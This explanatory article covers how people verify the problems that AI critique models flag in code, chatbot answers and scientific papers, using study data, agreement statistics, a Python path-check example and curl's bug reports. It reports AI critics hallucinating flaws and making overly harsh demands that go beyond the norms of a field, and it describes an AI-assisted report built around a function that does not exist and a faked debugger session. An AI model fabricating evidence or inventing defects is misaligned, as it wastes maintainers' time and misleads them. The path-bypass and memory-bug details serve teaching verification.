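# How people check the factual and logical claims made by AI critique models

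## Critique models and the people who check them

An AI critique model, or critic, reads a piece of work and lists problems in it. The work can be a computer program, a chatbot's answer or a scientific paper, written by a person or another model. Each entry in the list, called a flag, describes one alleged problem, and a person, called the checker, has to decide whether that problem exists.

Critics grew out of chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. If the raters overlook a mistake, training rewards it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented critics as a way to help these raters. By the time it published *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI was starting to build critics into its own rating work.

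### What a critic returns

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the basic arrangement. The critic receives a question together with an answer, and it returns comments, each of which starts from a quoted stretch of the answer. Take an invented case. Someone asks a chatbot how visits to the town library changed last year, and the answer reads: "Visits rose from 40,000 to 50,000, an increase of 20%. The figures come from the library's annual report." A critic might return this flag:

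A critique model might flag the percentage in "an increase of 20%" as wrong because visits rose by 10,000 from 40,000, which is 25%. Its suggested fix would be to replace "20%" with "25%".

The quoted passage shows where the problem is, the first sentence of the claim describes it, and the arithmetic is the evidence. A checker can confirm the flag in a few seconds by dividing 10,000 by 40,000. The flag would be correct even if the critic had suggested a wrong fix, such as "22%", because the original answer would still be wrong.

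Flags on longer work come with more evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran AI critics on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and asked for a main claim followed by quotations, with a comment on each. In one flag, the critic claimed that a program for simulating molecules could fail unpredictably on certain inputs. As evidence, it gave one sentence from the paper, a few lines of the submitted code and a warning from the documentation of SciPy, the software library that the code calls. Anyone checking that flag has to read all three and judge whether together they support the claim.

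A single comment can also hold two claims, one right and one wrong. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training models to judge answers, handles this with a prompt that instructs a model to split a critique into single claims and copy the exact words behind each, without correcting mistakes or supplying missing evidence. It helps human checkers to make the same split, because a comment like "this function is slow and returns the wrong value" may be right about the speed and wrong about the value.

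### Where people use critics

Critiques are still used in training, though often no human reads them. A reward model scores answers during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) prints a template in which such a model reads two chatbot answers, writes a brief critique and picks the better answer. A false criticism can lead the model to pick the worse answer without anyone noticing.

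Programmers probably encounter AI critics more often than anyone else. They submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes are merged. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. The instructions for such a critic can be simple. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* tells the model to act as the reviewer of another engineer's change and look for problems of correctness, performance, security and maintainability.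 Its comments then appear beside the relevant lines. Strangers also use AI to help write reports claiming security flaws, and the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl are very familiar with such reports.

Scientific publishing adopted AI critics because of the volume of papers. For the 2026 conference of the AAAI, a large meeting for AI research, the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews included no scores, replaced no human reviewers and cost less than a dollar per paper. In 2025, ICLR, another AI conference, had used an AI critic to give reviewers feedback on their reviews. Of the reviewers who received this feedback, 27% changed their reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without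 Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

### Why somebody has to check the list

Suppose the critic adds two more flags to the library answer. The first is that the answer gives no source for its figures, although its second sentence names the annual report. This is a hallucinated flaw, a problem that the work does not have. The second is that "visits rose" should read "the number of visits rose". This is a nitpick, a flag that is true but too minor to matter for the judgement at hand. Whether a flag is a nitpick therefore depends on the context. Trębacz and colleagues mention a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out. The same typo might be worth pointing out in a printed manual.

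Both kinds are common enough that people need to check the list before relying on it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists judged criticisms one at a time and accepted 82% to 86% of those from AI critics as correct, depending on the model. The best human reviewer of each paper reached 92% and the weakest 79%. Roughly one AI criticism in six was therefore wrong or too unclear to accept, even though the models were from late 2025 and were limited to five criticisms per paper.

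The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed gave a less favorable account. Among them, 35% reported inaccurate AI comments at least half the time, and 42% reported nitpicks that often. These figures do not contradict the scientists' count, because they are shares of developers rather than of comments, and people may remember the irritating cases best. On a scale from −2 to 2, authors and reviewers at the AAAI conference rated AI reviews 0.67 of a point above human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and overemphasize minor issues.

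A flag that persuades an author to act on it may still be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. But one developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments made no sense but looked plausible, so people rewrote working code to satisfy them and introduced problems.

### Precision, recall and the length of the list

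Two measures of a list of flags are precision, the share of flags that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic flags. Suppose a document contains eight flaws, of which five matter and three are trivial, and a critic returns ten flags. Six are real, each naming a different flaw, and four are hallucinated. Precision is 6 out of 10 and recall is 6 out of 8. Somebody then tells the critic to report only what is important and certain, and it returns four flags, three of them real.

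| | Ten-flag list | Four-flag list |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags that matter | 4 | 3 |
| Nitpicks | 2 | 0 |
| Hallucinated flaws | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 60% | 75% |
| Recall, all eight flaws | 75% | 38% |
| Recall, the five flaws that matter | 80% | 60% |

The precision figure overstates how useful the longer list is because it counts nitpicks as real. Only four of the list's ten flags were worth a reader's time. The shorter list wastes less of that time but leaves out one important flaw that the longer list catches. Someone who checks all ten flags learns the longer list's precision but not its recall, because two of the eight flaws are on no list, and counting them would mean going through the document again from scratch.

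The invented numbers follow a pattern that several groups have seen in practice. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain a hallucination or a nitpick. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in code review agents. Agents set to find every hidden issue could bury the real findings among spurious ones. A critic at a given skill level faces this trade-off, but a better critic can improve on both counts. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole code base and run code.

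The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms depends on who reads the flags. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic for automatic checks during training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They prefer precision for a critic that addresses working programmers, because people stop using a noisy tool. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compares a comprehensive review prompt with a default one that likewise asks only for important findings. A short or empty list from such a critic is weak evidence that the work is sound, since even the strongest code review agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) detected only about a third of the known defects.

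Trębacz and colleagues also write down what a single flag is worth to the person who receives it:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a made-up example, a real flag saves an hour of later repair, checking a flag takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. If 60% of flags are real, the average flag saves 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. If 30% are real, the result is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, and the team would do better to switch the critic off. The checker spends the ten minutes on every flag, true or false, so if checking took half an hour, even the critic with 60% real flags would lose the team time.

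### Checking, finding and working unaided

Checking a named flaw means deciding whether it is real, which is a different task from finding a flaw that nobody has named. To find the error in the library answer, a reader has to think of recomputing the percentage. Once someone has pointed out the error, checking it takes one division.

A person checks a claim unaided if they decide without any further AI opinion on the same question. They may still use compilers, calculators, libraries and search engines. The paid reviewers who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues could similarly run code and consult reference manuals.

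A compiler's result does not depend on anyone's impression of the flagged problem, whereas a second model supplies another impression, from a source much like the first. Someone who can only ask another model is passing on a second opinion rather than checking the claim themselves. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and found that pairs from two AI critics matched about 21% of the time, against about 3% for pairs from two humans. These matches include true criticisms, so the figure does not show that models share each other's errors, but it does suggest that agreement between two models should count for less than agreement between two people. The AAAI review system already included a self-critique stage meant to remove unsubstantiated claims, and readers still reported factual errors and misreadings.

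Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at fact-checking AI answers. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it displayed only search results and evidence. Unaided skill matters even where people normally use assistance, because without it nobody can tell whether the assistance is right.

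Newman and colleagues found that 67% of developers who use AI for review talk comments over with a model to refine and understand them. Under the rule, developers can ask a model what an unfamiliar function does but not whether the flag is correct, and in daily work a conversation easily moves from one question to the other. 89% of developers said that they check whether AI comments are valid or relevant, but this figure includes any method of checking.

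Some would restrict the use of models further. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* recounts that some reviewers for the 2026 ICML conference agreed to use no language models, and that the conference rejected 497 papers after it flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking that agreement. Others would remove the human checker. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues more generally that coding agents can replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in open-source programs. The best agents went from solving under 2% of its tasks to more than 70% by late 2025. That is impressive progress in writing repairs, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model's flags are correct. A SWE-bench task starts from an issue that people have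 already reported, and the project's tests determine whether the repair works, while someone checking a flag often has neither a reported issue nor tests.

What must a checker be able to do when a critic alleges a bug, disputes a source, or objects to an argument or a number, and is that easier than finding the flaw? Much of the appeal of critics depends on checking being easier, since people could then judge problems they would never have spotted. Checking looks obviously easier in the library example, but McAleese and colleagues warned that their reviewers might struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 28% found AI review feedback difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time.

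## What it means for a flagged problem to be real

A checker who calls a flag right may be making four separate judgements: that what the critic describes is present in the work, that it is an error by the standard that applies to such work, that it matters for the purpose at hand, and that the evidence in the flag supports the claim. A flag can meet some of these conditions but not others, so two careful people can agree on every fact in a flag and still disagree about whether it is right.

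### Four judgements in one verdict

Suppose the library in the earlier example counted 40,212 visits in the first year, and a critic objects that the chatbot's answer gives 40,000. Anyone with the annual report can see that the answer rounds the number. Whether the rounding is an error depends on the standard. A reply to a curious resident can round to the nearest thousand, but the library's audited accounts cannot. Similarly, a function may crash when it receives an empty list and still meet its specification, if its documentation rules out empty lists and no other part of the program sends one.

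A flagged problem can also be a real error and still be a nitpick. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a critic pointed out that a table gave "R-squared" values for tasks in which a model sorts cases into two classes. The label was wrong, because R-squared is the share of a quantity's variation that a model accounts for. Two scientists accepted the flag but rated it only marginally significant, because readers could still make sense of the numbers. The maintainers of curl similarly accept some reports as bugs but not as security vulnerabilities.

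How much a flagged problem matters depends on what the reader needs to decide. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders used gene data from healthy brains to explain changes in patients' brains. A scientist agreed that the objection was accurate but called it unconstructive, because the researchers could not realistically fix the problem. That is a good reason to leave it off a list of revisions, but someone deciding how far to trust the study's conclusions may still want to know about it.

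Checkers need to judge a flag's evidence separately from its claim, because a true claim can come with a bad argument. For example, the chatbot's "20%" would still be wrong if the critic had argued that visits rose by 12,000. One scientist, commenting on a flag on a genetics paper, wrote that they could not quite follow its argument about one set of results but that its broader point was valid. Rejecting a flag that is right is a false dismissal, even if the flag's argument fails.

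The opposite error, a false confirmation, is accepting a flag that is wrong. It is easy to make when the evidence for the flag is accurate. Gemini 3.0 Pro called one paper's method mathematically impossible because the paper drew conclusions about absolute amounts from data on relative amounts. This is a real problem in statistics, and a checker could confirm that in a textbook, but two scientists rejected the flag because the paper's method dealt with the problem.

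### How the form of a claim affects the work of checking

The easiest flags to settle are claims that one particular thing is wrong, because a checker can confirm them by looking at that thing. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged a heart rate in one paper that was impossible for a healthy adult. The text had two numbers switched, and a figure showed them correctly. GPT-5.2 flagged another paper because its abstract described a device as having no passivation (a protective layer), while a figure caption mentioned a plastic coating. In both cases the checker only needs to look at two places in the paper.

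Checking whether a flagged problem is real only works if the flag has a location. If a critic writes only that a paper "contains inconsistent numbers", a checker who finds none in the first table has to look at the second, and so on, with no clear point at which to stop.

An absence claim is a flag that something is missing from the work, such as a control, a proof step or a safeguard. A single passage can refute it, as the sentence naming the annual report refuted the claim that the library answer gave no source. To confirm it, a checker has to read everything that could contain the missing item. The median paper in Kim and colleagues' study came with two supplementary files and 18 files of code, and one paper had 8,285 files of code. Critics often get absence claims wrong. In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI critic had said something was missing when it was in the paper.

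To refute a claim that a paper lacks something, a passage has to contain that thing, and something similar may not be enough. A human reviewer complained that a paper about a prediction model lacked an ablation study, which removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. The paper did compare several versions of its model, but two scientists still accepted the complaint because those comparisons did not isolate what each type of information added. A checker who searched for the word "comparison" and stopped at the first result would have dismissed a correct complaint.

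When a critic says something is missing, it also implies that the work should include it. Nobody would flag the library answer for lacking a mathematical proof, because it doesn't need one. So even after reading the whole work and confirming that the item is absent, the checker still has to decide whether the work needed it.

Claims that a method falls below standard are the hardest to settle from the work alone. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for projecting global species losses from models with R-squared values between 0.05 and 0.36, which it considered weak. The values were accurate, but the scientist who rated the flag replied that the critic did not understand how hard ecology is, and that "R² of 0.36 is impressive!" To decide which of them was right, a checker would have to know what comparable studies usually achieve, or look at some of them.

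The right standard also depends on what the authors claim. GPT-5.2 criticised a study of bacterial communities for calling a relationship "universal" without testing it on other kinds of communities. A scientist found GPT-5.2's request for clearer limits "harsh, but correct", but added that people who model bacteria would not read the paper as claiming a universal law. An outsider who takes the word literally would consider the mistake more serious than a specialist would.

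A single flag can mix all these forms. In the earlier flag about the program for simulating molecules, the critic made three claims. The first was that the code passes a matrix to SciPy unchanged, which one line of code confirms. The second was that there was no safeguard against bad matrices, which a checker can confirm only by going through both the paper and the code. The third was that the method was therefore too fragile for what the authors promised. Judging this takes someone who knows how often such matrices turn up in real simulations. A checker who confirms only the line of code hasn't checked the two harder claims.

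### How 45 scientists rated the critics

The best evidence on how often flags are real comes from Kim and colleagues' study, published in May 2026. In it, 45 scientists from 25 institutions rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, most of them published in *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours on the work, or between nine and ten minutes per criticism.

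Each rating had up to three steps. The scientist first decided whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", and had to answer no if there was even slight doubt about any part of it. If the answer was yes, the scientist rated the point as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If the point was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

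The first step combines two of the four judgements, whether the thing is there and whether it is an error, and also requires the flag to be clear. A flag that fails may describe something that isn't there, apply the wrong standard or be badly written. The third step leaves out every flag that failed earlier, so the finding that GPT-5.2's evidence was sufficient 97% of the time covers only flags that a scientist had already accepted as correct and worth mentioning. It does not measure how convincing the evidence for the model's wrong flags looked.

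The exact acceptance rates, rounded earlier, were 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewer, 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The human rate is a demanding comparison because it covers only the best of up to three reviewers for each paper. The scientist who rated the criticisms also chose the best reviewer, so they were more likely to choose a reviewer whose criticisms they had accepted.

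GPT-5.2 moves ahead of the top-rated humans at the second step, when flags are judged for significance. It lost 13% of its flags as not correct and another 7% as not significant, while the top-rated humans lost 6% and 15%. In the end, 59% of GPT-5.2's flags were correct, fully significant and well supported, against 48% for the top-rated humans. Part of this difference arises because Kim and colleagues told the AI critics to report only significant problems, whereas human reviewers could list every typo they found.

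These percentages measure how often experts accepted a flagged problem, and experts sometimes accept one without verifying it. One scientist said they were not an expert in the analysis behind four AI flags on the same paper but that the criticism seemed reasonable or valid, and all four flags counted as correct. The scientists also received no training, and they could tell which reviews came from AI. Any of this could have shifted the rates, though nobody knows in which direction.

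### When a critic does not know the field

Scientists could add optional comments to their ratings, and 260 comments described a weakness of the AI critics. The most common complaint, in 54 of them, was that the critic did not know what was normal in the field. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. These counts include only problems that scientists chose to write down, so the share of flags with each problem may be quite different.

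Kim and colleagues' main example is a particle physics paper from an experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The physicists measured a signal by fitting a curve to their data, with some of the curve's parameters fixed at values taken from simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper did not list these parameters or supply a machine-readable version of the full statistical model, so nobody outside the experiment could reproduce the result.

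The scientist who rated the flag agreed that the information was not in the paper, but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper. They explained that CERN keeps the information internally, and that authors are not expected to publish everything needed for a full reproduction. There are exceptions, such as when researchers prepare data for theorists.

Here the critique was right that the paper had no table of parameters, but wrong that it should have had one. A checker without a background in physics could have read every page, found no table and confirmed the flag with complete confidence. It would have been more useful to check whether a few other papers from the same experiment included such a table.

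Perhaps particle physicists should publish more, and GPT-5.2's request was reasonable by the general standards of open science. That is a reason to change the field's rules, but it doesn't show that these authors broke them. A journal editor deciding whether to publish the paper would want the flag judged by the current rules, while a committee writing new rules on data sharing might find it quite useful. Checkers who disagree about such a flag should first find out whether they are using the same standard.

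### How often two experts agree

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every criticism, so 908 flags received two verdicts. The two scientists agreed on 85.8% of these flags, calling 743 correct and 36 not correct, and disagreed about the other 129. Kim and colleagues also report two statistics meant to correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, which suggests rather poor agreement, but Gwet's AC1 was 0.82, which suggests very good agreement.

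Both statistics use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For both kappa and AC1, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. They calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses how often two raters would agree if each accepted flags at random, but at their usual rate. The scientists accepted about 89% of flags, so two random raters would both accept 0.89 × 0.89 = 79% and both reject 0.11 × 0.11 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore about 80%, and real raters can exceed it by at most 20 percentage points. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. As one answer becomes more common, chance agreement rises in kappa and falls in AC1.

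The first column of the table uses the study's counts and splits the 129 disagreements evenly between the two scientists. The other two columns are invented. In one, the raters accept about half the flags, and in the other, the second checker accepts every flag without reading it.

| | Kim and colleagues | Half the flags accepted | Second checker accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 743 | 390 | 808 |
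| Both reject | 36 | 389 | 0 |
| They disagree | 129 | 129 | 100 |
| Observed agreement | 85.8% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 80.3% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 19.7% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The first two columns have the same number of disagreements, and kappa and AC1 both equal 0.72 when the verdicts are evenly balanced. They differ only when most flags are correct. The last column shows the danger of relying on AC1 or plain agreement. A checker who accepts every flag unread would score higher on both than the real second scientist did, but would have a kappa of zero.

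Statisticians disagree about whether to trust kappa or AC1. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Agreement was 84% and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 would always be appropriate. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes kappa's defenders, who point out that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the cases are much alike. They see a low kappa as a fair warning that the raters had few chances to show they could tell the cases apart.

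*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement always comes from an assumed model of how people rate, and it cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured. The verbal labels used for kappa values do not apply to AC1 either. Kim and colleagues call an AC1 of 0.82 "almost perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers that scale inappropriate for AC1.

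The counts are more helpful to a checker than either statistic. When one scientist accepted a flag, the other also accepted it 92% of the time, but when one rejected a flag, the other rejected it only 36% of the time. Random rejections would have matched 11% of the time. The kappa is 0.28 because 36% is 28% of the way from 11% to 100%.

AC1 therefore describes agreement on a flag picked at random, where a second expert will probably give the same verdict as the first. Kappa depends more on the flags that an expert has rejected, which a second expert would more often than not have accepted. Some of these disagreements may be shallow, because the rule about slight doubt let a scientist reject a flag for unclear wording. Even so, one expert's rejection is weak grounds for discarding a flag that could be important. It makes sense to have a second person check it, or to find a test that does not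 depend on opinion.

The disputed flags also make the correctness rates less exact than they look. Of the 908 flags, 82% were real if both scientists must accept a flag, and 96% were real if one acceptance is enough. This 14-point range is wider than the gap between the top-rated humans and any of the AI critics, although changing the rule would move the rates for humans and AI critics together.

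Experts agreed more about which AI flags were wrong than about which human flags were, with a kappa for correctness of 0.47 on AI flags and 0.12 on human ones. By the same calculation as before, when one scientist rejected a flag, a second agreed a little over half the time for AI flags and about a fifth of the time for human ones. One possible reason is that AI critics more often make plain factual mistakes, such as saying something is missing when it is there, and two people who look at the same passage will usually agree about those.

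The two scientists agreed much less on whether a problem mattered. They chose the same level of significance for 59.9% of the 743 flags that both accepted as correct. Kappa was 0.31 and AC1 was 0.44, so the choice of statistic makes less difference here. Three possible answers leave more room for disagreement than two, but 298 disputed flags is still a lot for specialists reading the same paper. A checker who dismisses a flag as a nitpick should still record that the problem exists, because the next reader may well think it matters.

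## Reproducing a claimed bug

Claims about software are often easier to check than claims about scientific papers, because a checker can run the program and watch what happens. When two experts disagree about a flag on a paper, they may only be able to settle it by asking a third. Some critics supply a reproducer, which is a program, input or list of steps meant to make the claimed bug appear. Running one still counts as working unaided, even if an AI model wrote it, because the checker relies on the result and not on the model's opinion. But a program can do what the critic predicted without having a bug, and a reproducer can fail because it contains a mistake.

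### A path check with two holes

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a small security problem. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. Its function used `startswith()` to check the path. CriticGPT objected that users could get around this check with symlinks or similarly named directories, and recommended `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. A symlink is a directory entry that points to a file somewhere else, so a program that opens the symlink gets the other file.

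This short function uses the same kind of check:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path, safe="/safedir"):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

`abspath` turns the path into a complete one and removes detours, so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd` and the function refuses it. The flag makes two claims about what gets through. One line is enough to check the claim about similar names:

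```python
os.path.abspath("/safedir_old/notes.txt").startswith("/safedir")  # True
```

`/safedir_old` is a different directory from `/safedir`, but its name begins with the same characters. The checker doesn't have to create it, because the faulty comparison only involves text.

The symlink claim depends on how the file system behaves, so it needs a test directory with a link in it:

```python
import tempfile

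base = os.path.realpath(tempfile.mkdtemp())
safe = os.path.join(base, "safedir")
secret = os.path.join(base, "secret.txt")
os.mkdir(safe)
with open(secret, "w") as f:
    f.write("from outside")

link = os.path.join(safe, "link.txt")
os.symlink(secret, link)
print(open_safe(link, safe).read())
```

This prints "from outside", so the second claim is right too. Either of two small mistakes in the test would have made it look wrong. If the checker calls `open_safe(link)` without the second argument, the function compares the link with the real `/safedir` and refuses it. If the checker creates the link with the relative path `"secret.txt"`, the system looks for that file inside the safe directory and doesn't find it. Both mistakes produce an error, as if the function had blocked an attack. A checker who believes that `abspath` follows links might not run the test at all. McAleese and colleagues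 noticed that their paid reviewers sometimes lacked this kind of knowledge about particular Python libraries.

CriticGPT's suggested fix needs a test as well. `commonpath` returns the longest path that two paths share, and the function has to compare the result with the safe directory:

```python
if os.path.commonpath([full, safe]) != safe:
    raise PermissionError(path)
```

CriticGPT's comment gives only the `os.path.commonpath` call, so the comparison is easy to forget. Without it, the check `if not os.path.commonpath([full, safe])` would let every file through, because two absolute paths on Linux always share at least `/`, and Python treats any non-empty string as true.

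The correct version closes only one of the two holes. It rejects `/safedir_old/notes.txt`, because that path and `/safedir` share only `/`. But it still accepts a link inside the safe directory that points to a file outside it, because `commonpath` compares only the text of the paths. To reject the link too, the function has to apply `os.path.realpath`, which follows links to their targets, to both paths before comparing them.

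| File requested | `startswith` | `commonpath` | `realpath`, then `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file in the safe directory | opens | opens | opens |
| File in `/safedir_old` | opens | refuses | refuses |
| Link in the safe directory to a file outside | opens | opens | refuses |

The first row matters because a function that refused every file would pass the other two tests. The last column isn't perfect either, since someone who can swap the file for a link after the check but before the file is opened could still get through.

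Whether the symlink hole is an error depends on what the function is for. The task given to ChatGPT doesn't mention links, and an administrator might put one in `/safedir` to share a file stored elsewhere. But the hole is serious if strangers can create links in the directory, for example by uploading an archive that the server unpacks.

### Finding out whether the bug is there

Most claimed bugs are in much larger programs. The data-transfer program curl runs on billions of devices and receives a great many security reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described many of them in blog posts, including *The pressure* and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

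A checker first needs the version of the program that the flag refers to, built with the same options. Getting it takes some skill with version control, which stores a project's earlier versions, and with the tools that turn source code into a running program. A checker who tests the wrong version or build can dismiss a real bug because the faulty code isn't in it. For example, curl's support for HTTP/3, a recent web protocol, is optional, so a bug in that code cannot appear in a copy built without it.

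The checker should read the reproducer before running it. A stranger's program may do harm, so it also makes sense to run it on a disposable virtual machine. Reading a reproducer takes enough programming skill to follow each command, but it can save a lot of time. In May 2025, a user of HackerOne, the website where curl received security reports, claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* by evilginx (2025), came with a patch, a server program, a launch script and the "expected output" of a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program). The output showed a crash in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

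*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the reported function did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. Searching source code for a function name takes seconds, but that may not end the discussion. Harry Sintonen, a security researcher who examined the report, pointed out that the reporter could answer such questions by citing an older or newer version with a made-up identifier. The checker then has to look for that version too.

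Reading the reproducer also shows whether it changes the program it is supposed to test. If a patch inserts harmful data directly into curl, the test shows what curl does with the data, but not whether a server could get the data to that point in the code.

A crash is easy to see when the checker runs the reproducer, but many memory errors have no visible effect on a particular run. C programmers therefore use tools such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it detects an invalid use of memory. Without such a tool, a checker may take a run without a crash as proof that there is no bug. It also helps to repeat the run with a harmless input, because if the program still crashes, the test setup may be at fault.

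A good reproducer removes much of this work. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, an earlier version of the same protocol. She had found it with OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. Her report included a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and Stenberg writes that the security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

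### Finding out what the behaviour means

After seeing the program behave as claimed, the checker has to read the documentation and specifications carefully to establish what it is supposed to do. HackerOne's *CRLF Injection in HAProxy PROXY Protocol via CURLOPT_HAPROXY_CLIENT_IP allows IP spoofing* concerns an option through which an application gives curl a network address. If the application passes on text with line breaks instead, an attacker who controls the text can forge an address. The documentation calls for "a valid IPv4 or IPv6 numerical address". The reporter took this to mean that curl would check the address, but it can also mean that the application has to supply a valid one. The report was closed as "not applicable". A checker who hadn't read the documentation would probably have confirmed the report, since curl did pass the text along.

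Finding the cause means tracing the failure back to the decision in the code that produced it, which requires debugging skill and some knowledge of how the program's parts fit together. In the HTTP/2 case, a server interrupts an upload in a particular way, and curl mistakenly keeps a pointer to its record of the transfer. The application then frees the memory that holds the record. As curl shuts down, it downloads more data from the server into that same memory and uses the old pointer again. It reads the address of a function to run from that memory, and the server can now choose that address. A checker who saw only a crash, the most likely result of an attack, could have mistaken this for a minor bug.

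Not every reproducible failure is urgent, so the checker also has to ask whether real use can reach the faulty code. This takes knowledge of how people use the program and what an attacker controls. For the HTTP/2 attack to succeed, someone must upload roughly 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, and the program must use memory in a pattern that differs between systems. The attacker then has about 23 bytes of space to work with. The curl team therefore rated the flaw HIGH but not CRITICAL. Stenberg complains that many other AI-assisted reports combine options in ways nobody is likely to use. Some describe a failure that happens every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it immediately.

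Finally, the checker tests the proposed fix with the reproducer, with ordinary inputs and with the project's existing tests. The checker also needs to be able to write tests for cases the reporter did not think of. The curl project runs about 200 automatic checks on each proposed change, but these may not cover the new problem. A checker who tries only the reported case can accept a patch that leaves a related flaw unfixed, as `commonpath` does. Stenberg says researchers now run AI tools on each newly announced curl fix to look for such omissions.

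### From invented bugs to trivial ones

curl started its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report vulnerabilities, in 2019. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. By the end of 2023 the programme had received 415 reports, of which 64 described vulnerabilities and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other 66% were neither.

AI made the bad reports harder to dismiss. In December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. The report was well written and included a fix. Stenberg read the code three times within nineteen minutes, found nothing and asked where the overflow was. After several confused replies from the user, he closed the report the same afternoon.

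By July 2025, only about 5% of the security reports submitted to curl that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% were "AI slop" and suspected AI in many of the others. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent half an hour or more on each report, and sometimes up to three hours each. Stenberg's list *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* had 36 entries by November. On January 31, 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

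A few months later the invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, dates the change to spring 2026 and objects to people who still call the reports slop, because they are typically accurate. The end of the bounty may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of improving AI models. In early February, Stenberg thought ending the bounty might not make much difference, but when curl announced its return to HackerOne for March 1, he wrote that the flood of reports had largely stopped. Other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen the same surge in 2025, so money was probably not the whole explanation. The lull was short. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were detailed and high quality.

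The new reports usually described something real that was not a vulnerability. In *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*, Stenberg counted seven reports in a week, one of which was a vulnerability, and wrote that recent reports often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In June, a security engineer at Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, sent a list of 22 issues. When Stenberg described the list that week, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

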